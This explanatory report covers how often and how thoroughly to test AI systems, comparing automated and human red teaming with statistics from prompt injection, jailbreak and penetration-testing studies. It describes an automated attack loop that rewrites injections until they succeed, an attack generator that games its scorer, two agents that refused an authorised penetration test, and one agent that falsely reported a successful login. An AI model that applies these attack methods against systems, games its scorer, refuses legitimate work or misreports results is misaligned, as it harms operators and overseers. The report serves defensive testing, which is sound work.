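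If the seven specialists in that claim each work 35 hours, they have 245 hours a week. If they spent all of it on reported flaws, at 3.5 hours each, they could deal with 70 a week. Nine times as many would leave 23 minutes for each. AI tools could plausibly save that much time, since many reports are duplicates or concern code that a product never runs. But the team might also be checking each report less carefully, or it might have had time to spare before. Gremlin's account is one company's description of itself and does not show how many serious flaws the team missed.

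The Cloud Security Alliance's *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* (2026) seems to support Bull. In its survey, only 4% of security teams named staffing or skills as their biggest challenge when investigating problems in live systems, while 54% named telling real threats from flaws that nobody could exploit. But telling them apart takes staff time, so an understaffed team could reasonably have given the second answer. The survey's co-sponsor, Miggo Security, also has an interest in the result, because the report recommends monitoring running applications instead of hiring more analysts.

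BSIMM cannot settle the question either. Its average ratio had already reached 3.01 in the edition before 2023, too early for AI-written code to explain much of the rise. According to the BSIMM16 announcement, the number of companies that rank risks to decide where AI-written code is safe to use rose by 12%, and the number that add custom rules to automated code review, partly to catch errors typical of AI, rose by 10%. The announcement does not say whether those companies also hired more specialists.

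AI has probably made the number of developers a worse guide to the amount of security work, but nobody has published a better ratio. A team can use its own records to compare how many serious flaws it learns of each week with how many it fixes. If the backlog keeps growing after duplicates and harmless reports are removed, the team needs more people or has to release less code. The firm with 300 developers might find that four specialists can easily keep up, or that even seven are too few.

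## How often should an AI system be tested, and how many attempts does a test need?

A team should test its AI system both on fixed dates and whenever something in the system changes, because each approach catches flaws that the other misses. The number of attempts in each test matters as much as the timing, since an attack can fail once and then succeed with the same wording.

### Testing by calendar and testing on change

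Tests on a fixed schedule are easy to plan, and a firm can book an outside tester months ahead. But any version released between tests goes unchecked. If a shop edits its AI assistant every week and tests it every quarter, 12 of every 13 versions reach customers untested.

Testing on change closes that gap, but only for changes the team knows about. A supplier may alter a hosted model without telling its customers. The text the assistant reads also changes without any release, for instance when a customer writes a new gift message. A newly published attack may also work on a system that hasn't changed in a year. Scheduled tests can catch these problems if someone keeps the test attacks up to date.

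AWS's *Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation* recommends testing an agent whenever someone edits its system prompt, gives it a new tool, changes the scope of its permissions, or changes how several agents are coordinated. These changes affect how the agent behaves, so ordinary code scanners miss the resulting flaws. Elsewhere, AWS also recommends testing after model updates and the addition of new data sources. OWASP's *AI security testing* describes how to test the separate parts of an AI system. The table matches changes to tests, partly based on judgement.

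| Change | Example at the shop | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | The whole regression suite, with each attack repeated, plus new attacks devised against the new version |
| System prompt | The developer rewrites the refund instructions | The regression suite, plus ordinary complaints to check that honest customers still get help |
| Tool | The assistant can now change delivery addresses | Forged requests sent straight to the tool's checks, then attacks through the chat that try to trigger the tool |
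| Data source | The assistant starts reading product reviews | Hostile text planted in a review that goes through the normal indexing, and searches from several accounts to check permissions |
| Permission | The assistant can now read orders from past years | Requests that the software should reject, plus attacks aimed at the newly available data |
| Security fix | The developer blocks fake manager's approvals | The original attack, reworded versions of it, and the rest of the suite |

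A new model version needs the most work because the old test suite can show an improvement even when the model is vulnerable to new attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then devised attacks specifically for the new version, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while devising the attacks.

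New tools can matter just as much. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A clean result in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the same model will resist attacks in another.

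Fixed rules in the surrounding software are much easier to test. The refund cap should give the same answer every time, so one attempt at each important case is usually enough. The shop's developer could request refunds that bring the day's total to £499, £500 and £501, ask for another customer's order, and send two requests at once. The simultaneous requests need repeating, because the result can depend on timing. OWASP recommends sending such requests to the access controls without going through the model.

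### What guidance says about timing

| Guidance | When something changes | By calendar |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Automated tests at each deployment and after the changes above | Automated tests on a schedule, and exercises led by people at intervals that match the risk |
| OWASP | At least before deployment | "Regularly" |
| Microsoft | After significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection | Every quarter for high-risk agents and every six months for lower-risk ones |

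AWS's advice on scheduling tests, *Regular security assessments and red teaming*, warns against red teaming only at the first deployment. The chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* in OWASP's verification standard is more specific about changes, requiring teams to rerun a stored test suite at every model update or release, even at the lowest of the standard's three levels.

Only Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* gives intervals. It calls them a reasonable starting point and cites no evidence for them. AWS considers it a mistake to rely on yearly or quarterly tests alone, arguing that quarterly testing of code that changes every week leaves most of the application untested most of the time. This argument is too strong for ordinary software, where a change to the payment page doesn't usually undo a test of the login page. It is more convincing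 for a language model, since one new sentence in the system prompt can affect any reply.

Both companies also sell automated testing, so they benefit if customers test more often. The experiments on Claude support testing after a new model version or tool, but they cannot show whether quarterly tests are better than yearly ones. Comparing the two would require records from many firms of when each flaw appeared and when a test found it, and none of this guidance cites such records. The effect of the interval between tests can still be estimated with some arithmetic.

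### How long does a flaw stay undetected?

Suppose a team tests every T days, and each test has a probability d of finding a particular flaw. The flaw appears at a random moment between two tests, so the average wait for the next test is T/2 days. On average it takes 1/d tests to find the flaw, which means 1/d − 1 further tests after the first, each T days apart. The average time undetected is therefore:

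T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

| Interval | Chance that one test finds the flaw (d) | Average time undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.9 | 223 days |
| Quarterly | 0.9 | 56 days |
| Quarterly | 0.5 | 137 days |
| Weekly | 0.3 | 20 days |
| Weekly | 0.05 | 137 days |

The values of d are illustrative. A weak weekly test can do much better than an excellent yearly one, but if it is weak enough, it does no better than a mediocre quarterly one. Someone who took one undeserved £60 refund a day from the shop would stay well below the £500 cap. If the fraud came to light only through a test, the shop would lose about £1,200 over 20 days and £13,380 over 223.

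Testing before each release helps with flaws that the release introduces. The first test then happens before any customer can reach the flaw, so the average falls to T(1/d − 1), assuming the same test runs again every T days. This cuts the average from 223 days to 41 for the yearly test, but only from 20 days to 16 for the weekly test. Testing before each release therefore saves the most time for firms whose scheduled tests are far apart.

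A serious weakness of the formula is that it assumes a flaw missed this week has the same chance, d, of being found next week. A suite that finds 30% of flaws may find the same three in ten every time. Run weekly, it would find those three after an average of three and a half days, but it would never find the other seven however often it ran, because for them d is zero.

A stored suite usually works more like this, because it sends the same messages each time. Suppose the shop's suite contains 60 fake approvals, all typed into the chat. If the flaw is in how the assistant reads gift messages, the suite will not find it, even if it runs every hour. If d is 0.9, a yearly test by someone who thinks to try the gift message would find the flaw after 223 days on average.

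Suppose that the weekly suite can find six of every ten new flaws, with d at 0.3 for each, and that only the yearly test can find the other four. The average time undetected is about 101 days, and the four hard flaws account for 89 of those days. Running the suite daily would cut the average by about 10 days, while holding the yearly test every six months would cut it by about 45. Once the suite runs weekly, the shop gains more by looking for new kinds of flaw than by repeating the suite more often. Microsoft similarly advises adding new attacks to each scheduled test.

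### Why one attempt proves little

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so identical messages can get different replies. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* gives the example of an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. A tester who tried once might see either result.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that a single attempt can miss unsafe answers. They gave Llama 2, a small and fairly old open model, 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak or rewording. None of the requests succeeded in their main benchmark. When they sent each request 100 times, a second model acting as judge found at least one unsafe answer for half of them.

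If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, a test of one attempt has a 99% chance of missing the flaw, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop's test described earlier produced three undeserved refunds in 2,000 attempts, a rate of 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who made one attempt from each of 500 accounts would have a 53% chance of getting at least one refund.

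If the true success rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n and smaller when p is higher, so a team whose n attempts all fail can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n.

For the overnight attack from 500 accounts, with £60 orders and no refund cap, this gives the following upper limits.

| Attempts in the test, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Refunds an attacker might expect from 500 attempts | Expected loss |
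|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 75 | £4,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 15 | £900 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3 | £180 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.75 | £45 |

The shop's developer might start with 20 hostile messages, which are useful for finding obvious flaws, but it would be weak evidence of safety if all 20 attacks failed. The £500 cap on automatic refunds limits the overnight loss more tightly than about 180 test attempts could, even if none succeeded. Testing adds more where no such limit exists, for example if the assistant could reveal another customer's address. OWASP warns against dismissing severe outcomes just because they seldom occur in tests.

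### When the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt's result doesn't affect another's. The 3/n rule also assumes that the test attacks resemble the ones a real attacker would use.

In some tests these assumptions are nearly true. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), researchers tried to make a small open model emit a tool call planted in a text it was summarising. Results varied only slightly more than they would have if the attempts were independent. The best type of attack worked about half the time. Ten attempts of that type had an estimated 99.6% chance of at least one success, or 93.6% if the attacker resent the same prompt each time.

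The assumptions fail badly in other tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, starting each task with a fixed injection and then revising it in response to the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table compares these results, and VentureBeat's for Opus 4.6, with what the formula predicts from the first attempt.

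| Model | Success on first attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Over 99% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | Up to 64 | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | Up to 64 | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | Up to 64 | 32% | 95% |

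The formula overestimates success when some attacks almost never work, because repeating those attacks adds little. *The Great Pretender* (2026) allows for this by giving each request its own probability of success. Suppose half of a team's test scenarios have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, only about 43% of the scenarios will have had at least one success. The formula would predict 63%, because it assumes a constant 1% chance.

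Replaying a stored suite of attacks predicts too little when attackers learn from their failures. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 looked the safest of the seven agents against fixed attacks, but Sonnet 5 was the most resistant once the attacks adapted. A team that chose between the two models by replaying a stored suite could easily have picked the one that was easier to attack. Attacks that had to change something in an application, such as by issuing a refund, succeeded less often than those that only had to alter the agent's answer, but they still worked on 8% of such tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. Models are also improving. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

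For the shop, trying new wording is therefore usually more useful than repeating the same messages. If its developer sends 20 messages 15 times each and all 300 attempts fail, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 1%. But if each message always gets the same result, the repeats add no information and the limit is still 15%, as it would be for 20 attempts. The correct limit is between 1% and 15%. If the developer instead sent 60 different messages five times each and all 300 attempts failed, the range would narrow to between 1% and 5%.

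A system that has withstood thousands of attacks can still be vulnerable. Willison (2026) describes an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. The 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.05%, but Willison points out that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. In a public contest that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

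In another contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), successful teams made an average of 89 to 506 failed submissions before their first success, depending on how the system detected attacks. The numbers varied enormously between teams, and contestants have more reason to persist than someone seeking a £60 refund. Still, a test of 20 attempts would often end long before such a team succeeded.

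Large numbers of attempts also need reliable scoring. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack appeared to work in 96% of cases when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but in only 2.7% when a model judged whether the answers were harmful. Many answers from one of the models just translated the request back into English. False alarms accumulate over many attempts, as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. The shop can mostly avoid this problem by counting the undeserved refund requests that reach its software, which requires no judgement about wording.

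### How much do AI penetration tests vary?

When an AI agent carries out the test, its behaviour also varies from run to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured this variation in 400 automated penetration tests. Four models each attacked the same kind of server 100 times with the same instructions. The server had three deliberate weaknesses: a practice web shop open to SQL injection, a login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in.

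The last column below is calculated from Erdem's results and assumes that the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs that exploited all three weaknesses | Runs that found the SQL injection | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding the SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 3 |
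| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 6 |

The models failed for different reasons. In 52 runs, Qwen declared the job finished before it had exploited everything. GPT-4o-mini reached its step limit in 23 runs. Claude failed only when an overload at Anthropic cut a run short, which happened 39 times, and its other 61 runs succeeded completely. In an earlier draft, Erdem had mistaken these interruptions for refusals. A team that uses an AI tester should therefore check why a run ended before treating it as a clean result.

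Repeated runs also shorten the time a flaw stays undetected. Suppose the firm with 300 developers runs a tester like Qwen once a month, and a new SQL injection flaw appears. If d is 0.44, the flaw stays undetected for 53 days on average. Six runs each month raise d to 0.97 and cut the average to 16 days, almost the minimum for monthly testing. Repeated runs don't help with flaws that the tester never finds.

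Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target to measure a success rate. Even 30 runs leave a margin of about plus or minus 18 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. A team that only wants to find the flaw may need far fewer. The study covers one target with simple weaknesses, and its instructions specified which tools the models should use. The models are also well behind today's best, which would probably find such weaknesses nearly every time. The results of today's best models might vary just as much on harder weaknesses, but the study doesn't test that.

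### A schedule for each firm

The schedules below are a judgement based on this evidence, and no study has compared them with alternatives. All three firms run the same core automated tests, and the larger ones add more manual work and more frequent checks between releases.

| When | 12 people | 300 developers | 3,000 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt, tool, data source or permission | Checks of the fixed rules, and 300 attempts through the assistant | The same, with a specialist's review of new tools and permissions | The same, built into every AI team's release process |
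| A new model version | 2,000 attempts, and an afternoon of new attacks by hand | 2,000 attempts, and two days of new attacks by a specialist | 2,000 attempts, and a week of new attacks by a full-time AI tester |
| Between changes | 100 attempts a week | 500 attempts a week, with software that revises failed attacks | 500 such attempts a day |
| Attacks by hand, by calendar | Half a day every quarter | Two days every quarter | Every month for the refund assistant, and every six months for the handbook search tool |
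| Outside penetration test | If the firm could not survive the worst outcome, the data is sensitive or a customer requires it | Every year | Every year, and before an assistant gains new power over money or personal data |

The 300 attempts could be 60 messages sent five times each. Software can produce the 60 messages by rewording the developer's original 20. The shop makes its 100 weekly attempts mainly to check for changes that its supplier has not announced. If such a change raised the success rate of these attacks from almost nothing to 5%, 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. If it raised the rate to only 1%, the chance would be 63%, and the shop might need another week or two to notice.

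Manual sessions are meant to find flaws that the stored test suite cannot detect. If each session has a 50% chance of finding such a flaw, it would go undetected for an average of 137 days with the shop's quarterly sessions and 45 days with the largest firm's monthly sessions. The shop's refund cap limits its daily loss until the flaw is found. The firm with 3,000 developers also hosts a small model that screens messages for abuse, and should retest that model each time it is fine-tuned.

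A release should stop if any request gets past the fixed rules. A few undeserved refund requests from the model need not stop it, because the cap is there in the expectation that some attacks will fool the model. A clear rise in these requests since the last version should stop the release. But a change from one successful attack in 300 attempts to three could easily be chance, so the team should run more attempts before deciding.

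The shop can reduce this work by releasing less often. Ten edits to the system prompt in a month need ten rounds of testing if the developer releases them separately, but only one if they go out together. The developer should release a fix for an attack already under way without waiting for the other edits.

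## What do automated tests find, and what do human testers find?

Automated tests work best when the goal of an attack is already defined and software can tell whether an attempt reached it. They can then try thousands of variations cheaply. Human testers make far fewer attempts, but they can notice problems nobody asked them to look for. Published comparisons only roughly support this division. In most of them, people and software had the same fixed goals, so the human testers had little chance to notice other problems, and several come from organisations with an interest in the result.

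### How an automated attack test works

Suppose the 12-person shop wants to know whether a customer can talk its assistant into an undeserved refund. An automated test that learns from its failures has five parts:

1. The goal defines a successful attack, in this case a refund request for an order that arrived in good condition.
2. The generator, usually a language model, writes a batch of hostile messages.
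3. The target, a test copy of the assistant, responds to each message.
4. The scorer rates how close each response came to the goal.
5. For the revision, the generator receives earlier attempts with their scores and writes a new batch.

The last four steps repeat until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used a search of this kind to attack AI agents through prompt injection. The generator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote eight candidates in each round. A second model rated every attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain pass or fail would not have helped the generator improve. The generator also received the target's responses. To avoid refining a single idea, the search kept the best candidates of several lengths and types. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

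The table compares this search with a single stored attack across 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, travel bookings and workplace chat. The percentages are shares of scenarios.

| Model, with no added defence | Stored attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
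| MetaSecAlign 70B, a Llama model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Newer models would probably do better in both columns, but the gap between them matters more. A team that had tried only the stored attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was safe. Nasr and colleagues also attacked 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because an injection cannot change the plan in most of these scenarios. Like the refund cap, such designs do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

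### How scorers go wrong

Any of the five parts can fail, but a scoring error is especially harmful because the generator learns from it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked one defence, their score depended on how likely the target was to produce a chosen phrase. The generator learned to raise the score by repeating the phrase many times, which showed only that language models tend to repeat text they have just been given. To guard against this problem, known as reward hacking, the team checked all its attacks by hand.

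Scoring is hardest for jailbreaks, where the scorer has to decide whether text is harmful. Some teams use a classifier trained for the purpose, and others give a general chat model marking instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared one classifier and three small chat models with the majority view of human labellers on 596 responses. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the scorer flagged. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

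| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The same responses could therefore support a claim that 53% of attacks succeeded or that only 3% did. Multiplying the classifier's rate by its precision gives 44%, close to the human figure, but this correction doesn't help when a scorer misses most of the harm. The chat models also reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts when Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful text and left the rest unchanged. Gao used old models and did not tune their instructions, so a team using a current commercial model should expect better results.

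Better models still make mistakes, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 90% of attacks on GPT-5 as successful, about 25 percentage points more than human raters. A correction step brought the figure down to 70%. In *RedDarwin* (2026), a DeepSeek model agreed with one human rater on 95 of 100 responses and with another on 96. The model used a five-point scale and counted only the top score as a success, which probably removed many borderline cases.

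*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses, and on a balanced selection of these, four scorers did only slightly better than chance on average. One of the four, the HarmBench classifier, had agreed with people on 90% of responses in Gao's test. Much of the difference is probably because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated scorer had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any scorer gets right.

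Doubtful cases like these matter most in large tests. One of the attacks in the study generates up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps the one that a scorer rates most harmful. This selects for the scorer's mistakes as well as real successes. The choice of scorer can also change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based scorer gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the scorer, the rates were 64% and 36%.

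The shop can avoid most of these judgements by counting refund requests, but automatic checks also make mistakes. AgentDojo checks what an agent did, but Nasr and colleagues found cases where the check was wrong and had people rule on appeals. Before relying on a scorer, a team should read a sample of the attempts it marked as failures as well as those it marked as successes, because any attacks it missed will be among the failures.

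### What a human tester does differently

A person following the same five steps is slower but can change the goal partway through. A tester seeking a refund might see the assistant mention another customer's delivery date, and stop pursuing the refund to find out what else the assistant will reveal. A program testing only for refunds would record the same reply as a failed attack and move on.

People also look for the reason an attempt failed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses records from an online platform for attacking language models. Manual sessions averaged eight attempts, with irregular pauses while people read the replies, whereas automated sessions averaged 472.5. One person got a secret on the twelfth attempt by disguising the request as a game. An automated session needed 614 attempts to get into a hidden database table,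 and Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up after a few dozen.

Professional testers rarely work without software. In a penetration-testing trial described below, all ten professionals ran automated scanners. The best also did thorough manual analysis, while weaker testers relied on the tools and did not check their results.

### Scripts against typing

Mulla and colleagues studied Crucible, a platform that sets capture-the-flag challenges in which players must, for example, extract a secret from a model or misuse a database connected to it. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days, ending in March 2025. The researchers counted all of a user's attempts at one challenge as a single case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the cases that involved automation and 47.6% of those that did not.

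Only 347 pairs, about 5% of the total, involved any automation. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairs where they relied on automation alone, and in 63.1% of the 187 where they mixed automated and manual sessions. The success rate may have been lower for mixed sessions because people often turn to a script after failing by hand.

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on many of them only a handful of people used it. Differences in difficulty between the challenges therefore do not explain its advantage. Differences between the users are harder to rule out. People who write scripts can program and have decided to persist, and both would probably help them succeed by hand too. The median user made only 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved a challenge. Most of these casual users would have been in the manual group.

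The labelling of sessions adds to the problem, because Crucible did not record whether a person or a script was typing and the researchers had to infer it. They began with rules that labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. The label therefore partly measures persistence, which itself raises the chance of success because only about 2% of individual attempts worked. A statistical classifier and two language models then helped label less obvious sessions, but the two language models disagreed widely, with Claude 3.7 identifying 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identifying 881. A user who ran one script and then solved the challenge by hand also counted as an automated success.

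When manual attempts succeeded, they were faster than automated ones. Mulla and colleagues say they were about five times faster, although the medians they report, 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones, imply nearly eight times. They acknowledge that selection affects this result too. People rarely write a script for a puzzle they have just solved by hand in two minutes, so scripts are used mostly on the harder puzzles.

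All the researchers worked at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and develops tools for automated red teaming. They disclose most of these weaknesses, but the title of their paper overstates the evidence. The study compares people who used scripts with people who did not, so it is good evidence that persistent testers should automate but weak evidence about what software would find without human testers.

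### A crowd against one automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attacks more directly. They held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Their automated search had also attacked 29 of the contest's scenarios. Each scenario combined a model, a defence and a harmful action that the attacker had to make the agent carry out.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
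|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| One run of the automated search, with up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The first row favours people because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. If each of 200 independent participants had only a 2% chance of breaking a particular scenario, at least one would still succeed about 98% of the time. The search had only one run at each scenario. Three independent runs would have raised its 69% to at most about 97%. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would have helped the search considerably.

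The individual results are much closer. The gap between 75% and 69% is about two scenarios out of 29, and the person with 75% was the best of only three who tried every scenario. These three may also have put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest shows that a skilled person can match or beat this search, but the other two people did worse than it.

The individual results are more useful to a firm deciding whether to hire one tester. The pooled result is a better guide to what will happen once the assistant is open to the public, because there will also be many real attackers and only one has to succeed.

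### AI agents against professional penetration testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on the live network of a university computer science department, with about 8,000 machines. The targets were ordinary servers and devices, so the trial is more relevant to the shop's accounts and servers than to its assistant. Ten professionals each had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also tested six existing AI agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to several other agents at once.

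The researchers scored each flaw on its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it. The table shows selected rankings among the ten people and the five agents that reported anything.

| Place | Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Model cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | – |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | $59 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | – |
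| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | $18 |
| 11 | Codex, an OpenAI coding agent | 7 | 57% | Not reported |

Three of the existing agents found nothing because two refused the task and one stalled. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

False findings were the agents' clearest weakness. Across both versions of ARTEMIS, 15 of 22 reports were valid (68%), compared with 69 of 71 from the professionals (97%). In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen immediately that the login had failed. At a small firm, the developer would have to check each false report.

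The version that came second cost $59 an hour, while the other cost $18. The $59 is close to the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional, based on average American salaries. However, they paid each participant a flat $2,000, or about $200 an hour for ten hours' work. The agents' costs also leave out the researcher who watched them at all times and the university employee who monitored the network. A firm that ran an agent on its live systems would need somebody to do the same.

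People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS struggled to operate. But only ARTEMIS broke into one old server. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load its page, and the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line. The agents could also investigate several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

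After the main trial, the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw at one or more hint levels, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but had not identified where to use them. It also tended to report a minor flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals used one flaw to reach the next.

The ranking is only a rough guide to performance in a normal penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the trial and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. The sample was too small for useful statistical tests, and the researchers who built ARTEMIS also created the scoring system.

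### What newer systems can do

Setting up an automated test used to require programming. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that sets up the test from a goal the user states in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scorers, then writes the test, runs it and reports the results. In a demonstration on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, it ran 674 attacks in about three hours without anyone writing code.

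The reported success rate was 85%, but only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) produced full jailbreaks. Another 20 produced partial ones, and 253 ended in refusal. The 85% matches 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks, so it appears to include 152 low-severity findings that the researchers also classed as refusals. One model, Kimi K2, both wrote and judged the attacks, so any blind spot it had would have affected both the attacks and the judgments. The researchers, who also work at Dreadnode, did not compare the agent's choices with those of an expert.

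The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is plausible for running the tests, but less plausible for understanding the results. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 573 findings would need about 19 hours to review them. The system lets users correct its verdicts and recalculates the totals when they do.

The strongest results for automated testing come from ordinary software code. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first released only to selected partners so they could secure their software. Anthropic (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and exploiting them, which means writing code that turns a flaw into a working attack.

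In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a sealed environment and ask the model to find a flaw. The model first ranks the program's files by how likely each is to contain one. Separate copies of the model then take different files, read the code, guess what might be wrong, and run the program to test those guesses. A final copy checks whether each reported flaw is real and important.

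About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, costing less than $20,000 in total, found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other flaws. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. In another test, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview can combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack, which the best professionals in the university trial did and ARTEMIS often failed to do.

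Reliable scoring helps explain these results. The team looked mostly for memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them with certainty. Severity is more subjective, so Anthropic hired professionals to review the reports. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases and were within one level in 98%.

Outside evidence supports the claim about exploits more clearly than the claim about finding flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit-building, and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend. The model's successor, Mythos 5, is modestly better.

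The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations also rose after the release, reaching 262% above the 2025 level in May 2026. Part of the rise may come from more searching, since Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. On curl, a heavily audited program that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main practical gains may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Both would save human time, and false alarms were the main weakness of the agents in the university trial.

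### Can software find a harm that nobody listed?

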